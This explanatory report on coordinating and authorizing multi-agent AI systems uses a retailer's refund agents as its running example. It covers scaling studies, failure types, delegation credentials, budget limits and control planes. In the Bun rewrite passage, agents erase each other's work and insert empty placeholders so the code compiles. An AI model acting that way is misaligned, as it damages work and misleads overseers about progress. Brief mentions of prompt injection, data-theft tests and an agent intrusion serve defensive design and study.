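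People seem to pay more attention when they have more to consider. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans over taste or efficiency rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they were at least reading the plans.

A manager approving refunds with the company's money may be more careful than a programmer clicking through shell commands. The retailer can test this by occasionally adding fake refund requests with obvious errors to the approval queue and counting how many its managers catch. If they miss most of them, the retailer could send them fewer requests or have the refund server check the prices before a request reaches them.

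## How are many agents coordinated, and when does it help?

One agent can handle the refund for a broken kettle, because each step depends on the one before it. Other jobs have parts that can be done in parallel. Suppose returns of the kettle double in a month and the retailer wants to know why. The reason could be in 3,000 customer emails, the factory's quality reports or the courier's damage claims. A single agent would read these one after another, and its context would fill up. Three agents could read them at the same time, but then something has to divide the work, decide what information the agents share and combine their answers.

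Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as four parts:

```
S = (A, E, C, Ω)
```

*A* is the set of agents, and *E* is the environment they share, such as the retailer's archives and tools. *C* is the communication pattern, meaning who can send messages to whom. *Ω* is the orchestration policy, which covers how the system combines results, whether an orchestrator can overrule a sub-agent, and when the work ends. Two teams with the same models and tools can therefore perform differently because of *C* and *Ω* alone. The study compares five designs:

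| Design | Who sends messages to whom | How it would investigate the kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | One agent reads all three sources in turn |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to a final step that joins them | Three agents each write a report, and the final step puts the reports together |
| Centralized | An orchestrator and its sub-agents | The orchestrator assigns a source to each sub-agent, reads the findings and may ask for more |
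| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | Three agents compare findings over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator and its sub-agents, with some messages between sub-agents | As in the centralized design, but the agent reading emails can also ask the one reading damage claims |

The independent design is deliberately crude. Its final step doesn't compare the agents' answers or vote on them, so any gain comes only from working in parallel. A company that ran three agents independently would probably at least compare their reports.

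### One experiment, six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT first published their study in December 2025 and have since revised it. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a design, a benchmark and one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five designs had the same tools and task prompts. They also tried to give each design the same amount of computation by allowing a single agent more rounds than each member of a team. Otherwise, a team might do better only because it used more computation.

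The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answering a junior analyst's questions about companies | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
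| WorkBench | Office work with email, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administering a computer from the command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft from a recipe | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

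The 80.8% gain on the finance questions is relative, since the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. Across all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents regardless of the task did not improve results on average.

The run records help explain the extremes. For a finance question, one sub-agent looked at news and regulation, a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered less of it. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up budget the team needed for the task.

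The kettle investigation is like the finance questions, but a single refund is more like the diorite wall because its steps have to happen in order. If the retailer split a refund between an agent that finds the order, one that reads the policy and one that pays, they would still have to work one after another.

### How firm the headline figures are

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation they fitted to predict success from the model, the task and the design. In that equation, adding agents raises the predicted success rate slightly, and a high single-agent score reduces the benefit. The two effects cancel out at this point on the equation's standardised scale:

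```
0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.170, or about 45% of tasks
```

Both numbers are uncertain. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the p-value for the 0.236 rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same benchmark. The researchers call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a term that remains significant under the stricter test. But that term shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better.

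They also report that on the two benchmarks for software and command-line work, the 45% rule held for 94% of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. Judging by the scores, this seems to compare the single agent with the best of the four teams. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so a single agent that scored low through bad luck would often lose to the best of four teams. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule well, since single agents succeeded on 62.9% of its tasks and decentralized teams still did slightly better. Teams plausibly help less when a single agent is already strong, because there is less to improve, but the retailer shouldn't treat 45% as a fixed limit.

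The figures for errors are also easy to misread. The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, with hybrid teams at 5.1 and decentralized ones at 7.8. These are "trace-level" figures, which estimate from the text of each run how much extra work coordination failures cause. The more familiar measure is the task-level one:

```
task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate
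```

By this measure, teams amplify errors only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For instance, independent teams failed on an average of 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents. The trace-level figure is harder to interpret, because the study also records no coordination failures for independent agents, which don't coordinate. The trace-level figure didn't help predict success once the equation included the other measures.

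An orchestrator that reads results before combining them seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. But more coordination isn't always better. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler equation, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little to the predictions of success rates. The full equation is better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess, though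 these configurations came from the same six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation gives the same prediction for all three because they have the same general capability score.

| Design | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
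| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best, but that design wasn't best with any of the models. The equation's predictions were better for the centralized and decentralized teams, which took the top places. The best team improved on a single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model, which fits the idea that weaker single agents have more to gain. Even these models are no longer the newest, and one benchmark can't show how they would do on planning or office work.

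### More agents or more spending?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger gain for a similar kind of task. In this centralized system, a lead agent plans the research and starts several sub-agents, which search at the same time, each with its own context, and return condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. In one case, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

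Anthropic attributes much of the advantage to using more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or roughly four times as many as a single agent.

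When Kim and colleagues gave centralized teams and single agents equal budgets, the teams gained only 0.2% on BrowseComp-Plus. The comparison with Anthropic's result is loose because the models and tests differ, but together the results suggest that Anthropic's gain came largely from reading more. Kim and colleagues' budgets may not have been fully equal either. Centralized teams and single agents solved almost the same share of tasks, but the teams had 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.7 for single agents. If both had used the same number of tokens, those figures should be nearly the same.

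Reading more still helps when the material doesn't fit into one context. The retailer might pay for the extra reading to find out why thousands of kettles came back, but not to refund a single $62 kettle.

Using more computation also helps only if the agents don't repeat each other's work. Anthropic's early system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When three sub-agents were asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while the other two both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that it gives every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The instructions also suggest how many agents to use, from one for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

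### The dispute over agents that write

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published the day before Anthropic's account, argues against such designs. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both sub-agents the full task would reduce the misunderstanding, but they might still choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work.

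Yan concluded from this that agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and that every action contains decisions that may conflict with another agent's. He recommended using a single agent by default, and adding another model to compress its history if the task becomes too long.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic acknowledged that most coding tasks have fewer parallel parts than research and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan didn't object to the sub-agents in Claude Code, which at the time only answered questions and didn't write code. Two agents can read the retailer's emails without affecting each other, but if both reply to the same customer, one may promise a refund and the other a replacement.

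Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found designs that work, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others give advice. In one design, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's own figures, and they don't include the bugs the reviewer missed or its false alarms.

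The reviewer worked best when it started without the coding agent's context, an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything. A long context can make a model less accurate, and a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions can more easily question them. The coding agent keeps the full context, so it can decide which of the reviewer's objections to accept.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large task among other Devins. This took a lot of work to get right because managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and their instructions relied on information the other agents had never received. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

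### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, sorted failures like these into 14 types. Their data covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Later papers that apply the scheme, including *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025), describe the groups and types roughly as follows:

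| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation's history; having no clear condition for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
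| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the shares of the three groups at 42%, 37% and 21%, based on just over 200 runs. *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages changed between versions of the paper, so the order of the groups is more useful than the exact numbers.

The rarest group may still matter most for the final result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to agents that carry out investigations, and incorrect checks separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. They appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

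How agents communicate influences which failures occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined individual forecasts by teams of agents. In one forecast, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability from the earlier ones' thin evidence.

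Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because a group of capable members can still be badly organized. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support its own design, which relies on redundancy. Yan's experience partly supports the conclusion. He found that newer models are much better at passing on what a collaborator needs to know, but managing other agents still took dedicated work.

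The 14 types also assume that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents working for different parties, each with private information, fail in other ways too. For example, one agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. If the retailer's agent had to work with the courier's agent on damage claims, a list of failures from inside one company would be incomplete.

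### How errors add up over ten hand-offs

A short calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose a task passes through ten hand-offs between agents, each with an independent 95% chance of going right. If a checker catches and repairs three quarters of the errors at each hand-off, the error rate per hand-off falls from 5% to 1.25%.

```
without a checker: 0.95^10   ≈ 0.60
with a checker:    0.9875^10 ≈ 0.88
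```

Without the checker, about 40% of runs contain at least one error, even though every hand-off looks reliable. With it, about 12% do.

Real errors are rarely independent, which can make the result better or worse. If one ambiguous sentence in the returns policy causes most of the errors, they will cluster in the same runs, and more than 60% of runs will be free of them. But a checker that uses the same model may misread the sentence in the same way and miss far more than a quarter of the errors. The retailer can sometimes avoid this with a check that doesn't depend on a model's reading, such as comparing a refund with the price in the order database.

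The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If it does, the retailer pays to repeat steps, and each repeat is another chance to make a mistake.

### Sixty-four agents and one program

A software project from May 2026 shows how large a team of agents can grow when its work is easy to check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he had unusual access to the model as well as an interest in a good result.

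Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had it write down the rules. He tested the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. The work then ran through about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. Each reviewer saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

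Within about two minutes of starting the first full run, agents that shared one copy of the code were running commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner told them not to use those commands and divided them among four copies. Later, when some tests threatened to use up the machine's resources, he decided that instructions were not enough and had the operating system limit the agents' memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

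By the end, Bun's existing tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner says Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet had a regular release.

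Having dozens of agents write at the same time didn't contradict Yan's advice, because most of the decisions that could have conflicted had already been made. The old code determined what each part should do, the written rules determined how to translate it, and over a million automated checks showed whether it worked. Yan had noticed the same advantage in earlier many-agent demonstrations, such as building a web browser, and argued that most real software has no such simple test of success.

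The project also had no comparison group, so it can't show that 64 agents were better than 10. The estimate that the work would have taken three engineers a year is Sumner's own. The retailer has tests for whether a refund matches an order, but not for whether its agents treated a customer fairly, so it can't rely on the same method for difficult complaints.

### What an orchestrator controls

With a central orchestrator, the operator can see how the work is divided and stop new assignments from one place. When Bun's agents started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and that one change to their instructions ended the problem within a few hours. In a decentralized team, the operator might have to follow the messages between every pair of agents, which means 3 pairs for 3 agents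 and 45 pairs for 10.

The same arrangement spreads mistakes. The placeholders appeared because the workflow had given every agent the goal of making everything compile, and agents took it too literally. If the retailer's orchestrator misreads "refund the faulty kettles" as "refund the kettles", every sub-agent may do its part correctly and still send money to the wrong customers. A prompt injection that reaches the orchestrator can have the same effect. If the orchestrator fails, no sub-agent receives new work until it recovers.

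In Anthropic's research system, sub-agents return condensed findings to the orchestrator, so a mistake may be visible only in a sub-agent's own session log. As of June 2025, the orchestrator also had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they ran. Stopping such an orchestrator would prevent the next group from starting, but the current group might keep running. The operator therefore also needs a way to stop each sub-agent and has to make sure that limits on the orchestrator apply to its sub-agents too.

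For the kettles, the retailer could have several agents read the emails, quality reports and damage claims, but let only one agent issue refunds. The other agents then couldn't issue conflicting refunds, and the retailer could revoke the refund agent's credential without interrupting the investigation.

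## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

If customers return thousands of faulty kettles, a single agent with the only refund credential will soon have a long queue. The retailer could have an orchestrator divide the refunds among several sub-agents, but each would then need some authority to move money.

Authority passes along a chain. For example, a returns manager (the user) asks for refunds on recalled kettles. The retailer (the operator) sets the policy and supplies the credentials. The orchestrator gives each sub-agent a batch of orders, and each sub-agent sends its refund requests to the payment company (the endpoint).

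Information can be lost each time one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe orchestrators that shorten a task and pass on only part of it, along with a credential that identifies the running software but not the person who made the request. The manager may have asked for refunds on kettles from the March batch, but the sub-agent receives only "refund returned kettles". The payment company then receives a valid request for a refund the manager didn't ask for. In a 2026 industry survey cited by the review, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. The review treats such surveys as indicative, since the organisations behind them may have a commercial interest.

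### The narrowing rule

The usual safeguard is that each step may narrow the scope but never widen it. If *S* is the set of actions a party may take, then:

```
S(sub-agent) ⊆ S(orchestrator) ⊆ S(operator's grant)
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of or equal to", so an orchestrator that gives a sub-agent all of its authority still obeys the rule, although a sub-agent rarely needs that much.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, divides a scope into permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. When an orchestrator delegates, software outside the model combines the orchestrator's scope (1) with the scope that the sub-agent's role allows (2):

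```
resources              = R1 ∩ R2
actions                = A1 ∩ A2
data                   = D1 ∩ D2
forbidden combinations = X1 ∪ X2
```

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the orchestrator's scope and its own role's scope, but it inherits the prohibitions from either. Suppose the orchestrator may read emails and issue refunds, and the role of damage assessor allows reading emails and viewing photographs. The assessor may read emails but not view photographs, because the orchestrator isn't allowed to view them. If the orchestrator may not combine reading customers' addresses with sending outside email, the assessor can't either. A prompt injection can't change this result, because the model doesn't calculate it.

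The rule limits the damage a sub-agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the sub-agent's actions are correct. Muruaga leaves detailed checks of each call's arguments to other software, so a sub-agent allowed to issue refunds could still send one to the wrong customer.

Commercial products don't always apply the rule. According to Surapani and colleagues, one agent on Amazon Bedrock calls another under permissions attached to its role, not under a narrowed version of the authority the user delegated.

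### Credentials that carry the chain

An endpoint can check the delegation chain only if the credential contains it. The easiest shortcut is for the sub-agent to reuse the manager's token, but then the refund server can't tell the sub-agent from the manager. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this problem to two assumptions behind OAuth 2.0: that a person is present to give consent, and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. Agents often work long after the person has left, and call several services in one task.

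OAuth token exchange offers a better way. An agent presents the token it has to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can identify the user and the acting agent separately, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains. A simplified token for a kettle refund might contain:

```
{"sub": "returns-manager",
 "aud": "refund-server",
 "scope": "refund",
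 "act": {"sub": "refund-agent-3",
         "act": {"sub": "returns-orchestrator"}}}
```

The manager is the subject, "refund-agent-3" is making the request, and the orchestrator gave it the task. The refund server can now record all three. But Muruaga points out that recording the chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. The scope could stay "refund" at every step unless the authorization server has a policy that reduces it.

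*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user issue a signed credential with the agent's identity, its permissions and their limits. An outside service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed. Limits in a prompt or in the operator's own software don't give the service this information.

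In one example, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning about missing information. If the credential had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested a human review.

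Later proposals cover longer chains of delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires software to validate the whole chain and ensure that no step grants more authority than the delegator has. *AIP* (2026) uses tokens to which each agent can add a signed block of restrictions, and works across MCP and agent-to-agent connections. A service can verify these tokens without contacting the original issuer, which saves time but means the issuer doesn't learn how much the holders have spent.

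A signature proves that the holder of a key passed on some authority, but not that the manager intended this particular refund, because a model chose the steps in between. Surapani and colleagues don't expect more cryptography to solve this. They also rate the evidence for *AIP* and similar tokens as somewhere between a design argument and a prototype, and found no evidence from use across several organisations.

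### Agents from different companies

The retailer might need the courier's agent to check whether some of the kettles broke in transit. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this kind of request. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes it as standardising how agents find each other and exchange tasks. Agreeing on how to send a task doesn't determine what authority the receiving agent gets.

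Surapani and colleagues found no documented system to examine, so they constructed an A2A workflow between two organisations that share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store. The workflow met none of their seven requirements for authorizing agents. Each organisation can verify only the party it deals with directly. If the retailer delegates "damage claims for recalled kettles", the courier has no standard way to translate that into its own permissions, or to confirm that the retailer's orchestrator narrowed the authority it passed on. Cancelling the task at the retailer doesn't revoke the authority of agents at the courier.

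The two companies therefore have to agree on these matters themselves. The review recommends that every request include a verifiable caller, an intended recipient and a narrowed scope. The courier's agent should apply the courier's own policy before it accepts the task and again before it calls a tool. Both companies should keep records that an investigator can connect, without revealing more than necessary. A draft standard, Transaction Tokens for Agents, would pass the identities of the user and the acting agent, along with other context, through a chain of calls. Zhu and Wang note that it doesn't include a running budget.

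The protocols and delegation records describe the messages that agents are supposed to exchange. But agents that can write to the same folder or database could also pass information through it, so their actual communication may differ from the system's design.

### Eight permitted refunds, $300 too much

Suppose the retailer allows its orchestrator to refund $500 in total, and the orchestrator gives eight sub-agents a limit of $100 each. The narrowing rule holds because every sub-agent has a smaller limit than the orchestrator. Each then refunds $100, and every check passes even though the refunds total $800.

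```
each sub-agent:  100 ≤ 500
all together:    8 × 100 = 800 > 500
```

The rule compares each sub-agent's authority with the orchestrator's, but doesn't limit the sub-agents' combined authority. This doesn't matter for permission to read an order, because any number of agents can read it without using it up. It does matter for money, because sub-agents that each stay within the orchestrator's budget can together exceed it. *AIP* has the same gap, since its budget field is a ceiling for one token and the software that checks the token doesn't add up past spending. *AIP* leaves total limits to whoever runs the agents.

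The retailer could divide the money in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent's budget to cover its own costs plus the sum of its children's budgets. If the orchestrator spends nothing itself, each of the eight sub-agents gets $62.50, enough for one $62 kettle. Together they can't spend more than $500, but a sub-agent with two customers has to turn one away, even if another sub-agent has none.

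A shared counter avoids this waste because all the agents spend from the same balance. But two sub-agents could both read that $62 remains and both send a refund. The counter therefore has to check the balance and subtract the amount in one indivisible step, before the refund request is sent.

### What the counter has to survive

Zhu and Wang show that lost messages can cause agents to overspend even when the budget is divided carefully. In their example, workers A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments when they were allowed only two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time.

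Applied to the retailer, their solution has four parts:

- Only one agent can hold any given dollar of the budget. If the orchestrator passes $100 to a sub-agent, its own balance falls by $100.
- Before a refund request leaves, software reserves the largest amount it could cost and gives the request a permanent reference, so that a repeat doesn't count as a new refund.
- Every refund goes through a gateway that checks the reservation.
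- If no reply arrives, the money stays reserved until the payment company confirms what happened. A long wait doesn't prove that the refund failed.

In plain words, the balance must always satisfy this equation:

```
available + in transit + reserved + uncertain
          + spent + written off = issued
```

Suppose the sub-agents have completed three $62 refunds and sent a fourth but received no reply. Of its $500 budget, the retailer has spent $186, $62 is uncertain and $252 is still available. If nobody can ever establish what happened to the fourth refund, the retailer has to count that $62 as spent, even if the money never left its account.

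If a network failure splits the sub-agents into two groups, neither group can check whether the other has spent the last $100. Both can keep working only if the retailer divided the money between them beforehand. Otherwise, at least one group has to stop.

Zhu and Wang proved that their method keeps spending within the limit as long as nothing bypasses the gateway and the gateway's records survive a crash. They tested it with simulated failures, not in a production system. Budget overruns do occur in production, and they cite a catalogue of 63.

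### Information is harder to add up

Surapani and colleagues name total limits and enforcement during a run as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. The limit on totals is the only one of their seven requirements that no mechanism meets, and it concerns the combined use of information, not money.

One sub-agent might read the kettle customers' addresses, another the delivery times and a third the failed deliveries. The orchestrator could combine their findings to work out when a particular house is usually empty.

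A counter can't prevent this, because the harm depends on what the pieces reveal when combined, not on how many there are. Labels that track where data came from can show which sources contributed to a result, but not what the result reveals. This kind of violation may go unnoticed until a later audit.

Muruaga's forbidden combinations are a partial answer. Muruaga tested them by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results did not depend on a model's resistance to attack. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the checks reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four simulated settings. They also lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 points in another. The guarantee covers only listed combinations, so the retailer would have to list addresses and delivery times as a forbidden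 combination before an agent combined them.

### Finding the owner from outside

Delegation records help the retailer investigate its own agents, but they don't help the marketplace seller whose balance paid for a mistaken refund. The seller would need something like the identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose, which could link an agent to its user and to others with some responsibility, such as an insurer or a manager who reviews the agent's work. In a dispute, it could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf. An agent ID could hold this information and any certificates.

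Someone can break these links by stripping identity information from a message's metadata, and may be able to remove a watermark as well. A scammer also has little reason to register an agent under their own name.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing an agent to its owner without the owner's help. It uses the logs of companies that host models, which link each model call to a customer's account. The victim of an attack normally has no way to find the right log. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

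Suppose an unknown agent floods the retailer's support chat with false claims about broken kettles. The method would work as follows:

1. An authorized body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive signal in the chat's reply. This could be an unusual reference code.
2. The agent sends the reply to its model, so the signal enters the model host's log.
3. The authorized body gives the signal and a narrow time window to each participating host.
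4. The hosts search their own logs for matching sessions and the accounts behind them. They can then warn or suspend the account holder, or support a legal investigation.

In the researchers' tests, an exact search found every reference code they put in a conversation. But an agent's software may lose a code when it summarises a web page or transcribes a phone call, and a malicious owner can have all incoming text rewritten. The researchers therefore also used sets of five traits, such as topic, tone or page layout, which a classifier can recognise even when the wording changes. A session matches if it contains enough of the five.

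| What the agent read | Traits required | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

These results are for owners who don't try to evade detection, and deliberate rewriting can lower the detection rates considerably.

The last column matters as much as the one before it. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the correct one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, not as proof. Requiring all five traits on web pages lowers the false match rate to 2.0%, but also the detection rate to 86.3%.

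Detection rates may be lower in real use. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also can't trace models that owners run on their own machines. Even a correct match may lead only to a software supplier that pays for the model on behalf of many retailers. The supplier would need its own delegation records to identify the right retailer.

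### Tracing and privacy

People can have good reasons to use an agent without giving their name, for example to ask about an illness or report an employer. If every agent had to show a verified identity, each service it visited could record who had sent it. Surapani and colleagues warn that detailed delegation records may also contain health or financial information about people who had no part in the task.

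Chan and colleagues reply that linking an identity to an agent doesn't require making it public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorized parties, for purposes such as legal action. Or the agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. The log search doesn't require a public identity either, and the host doesn't show unrelated sessions to the body that requested the search. Chocron and colleagues recommend that hosts accept requests only from authorized parties, record each request and review each match before acting.

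This answers the worry about public exposure, but people still have to trust whoever holds the names or logs. A false match could put an innocent customer under investigation. Hosts can search only the logs they keep, so customers who arrange for a host not to retain their data gain privacy and become harder to trace. Cryptographic proofs could eventually show that some legitimate person authorized an action without revealing who, but according to Surapani and colleagues, there is no standard way yet to combine such proofs across several delegations.

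## Can one control plane govern agents from several vendors?

The retailer began with one refund agent but will probably end up with more. Its helpdesk supplier adds an agent to the helpdesk software, the finance team builds one to check invoices, and an employee installs one on her laptop. Each has its own settings, log and shutdown method. Several software companies offer to manage them all through a *control plane*, a central system for registering, configuring, monitoring and restricting many agents.

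### A term borrowed from networks

In a network router, the data plane forwards packets and the control plane works out where they should go. The Border Gateway Protocol belongs to the control plane because routers use it to exchange routes. Cloud providers use the terms similarly. A request to create a server or change who may access it goes to the control plane, and the server does its work in the data plane.

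In IBM's *What is an agent control plane?*, each agent runs its tasks and uses its tools in the data plane, while the control plane above it determines how agents are deployed, how they work together and which rules they follow.

Unlike a router's data plane, which can choose routes only from the table its control plane writes, an agent doesn't have to consult a control plane unless someone has connected it to one. Some central controllers manage network switches from several manufacturers, but only because those switches accept the same commands.

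A control plane for the retailer would start with a register of every agent, listing its owner, version and permitted tools. It would give each agent an identity, so that the refund agent and the invoice agent have separate access rights and log entries. It would distribute policies, so the retailer could set its refund limit once instead of in every agent. It would also collect records from all the agents and suspend any that misbehaved. IBM adds other functions, such as routing requests to the right agent and managing new releases.

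IBM also describes the control plane as an intermediary that applies policies before an action runs. In that role it is a gateway, and the agents' calls have to pass through it. Calls don't have to pass through the register, so a company can have a complete list of its agents and still be unable to stop any of them.

### Outside the loop, with a hand inside it

In December 2025, the research firm Forrester set out an influential version of the idea in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, which divides the software into three planes. The *build* plane contains what developers need to create agents, such as models, frameworks and tests. The *orchestration* plane fits agents into business processes, for example by passing a return from an agent to a manager and then to the accounts system. The *control* plane supervises all the agents, whoever made them. Forrester doesn't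 call these strict layers, because many vendors sell products that span two or three of them.

Forrester argues that governance must sit outside the other two planes so that monitoring and intervention still work when an agent or its platform behaves unpredictably. It gives two precedents. At Airbnb, a system that runs outside the service being tested automatically halts experiments when important measures drift too far. At JPMorgan, an independent function checks the AI models that other teams build.

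These are good examples of independence, but in both, the same company owns the supervisor and what it supervises. Airbnb can halt its own experiments because it runs them, but the retailer can't assume it could halt an agent that runs on its helpdesk supplier's servers.

A system outside the loop also can't block a tool call without an enforcement point in the call's path. Futurum Group, another research firm, makes the division between governing and enforcing explicit. Ashley (2026), in *Futurum Agent Control Plane Framework*, gives the principle that agents decide, control planes govern, execution environments enforce, and systems generate evidence. The framework has five layers:

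| Layer | What it controls | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Execution environment | Where the agent runs and what it can reach | The refund agent's only route to the payment company is through the gateway |
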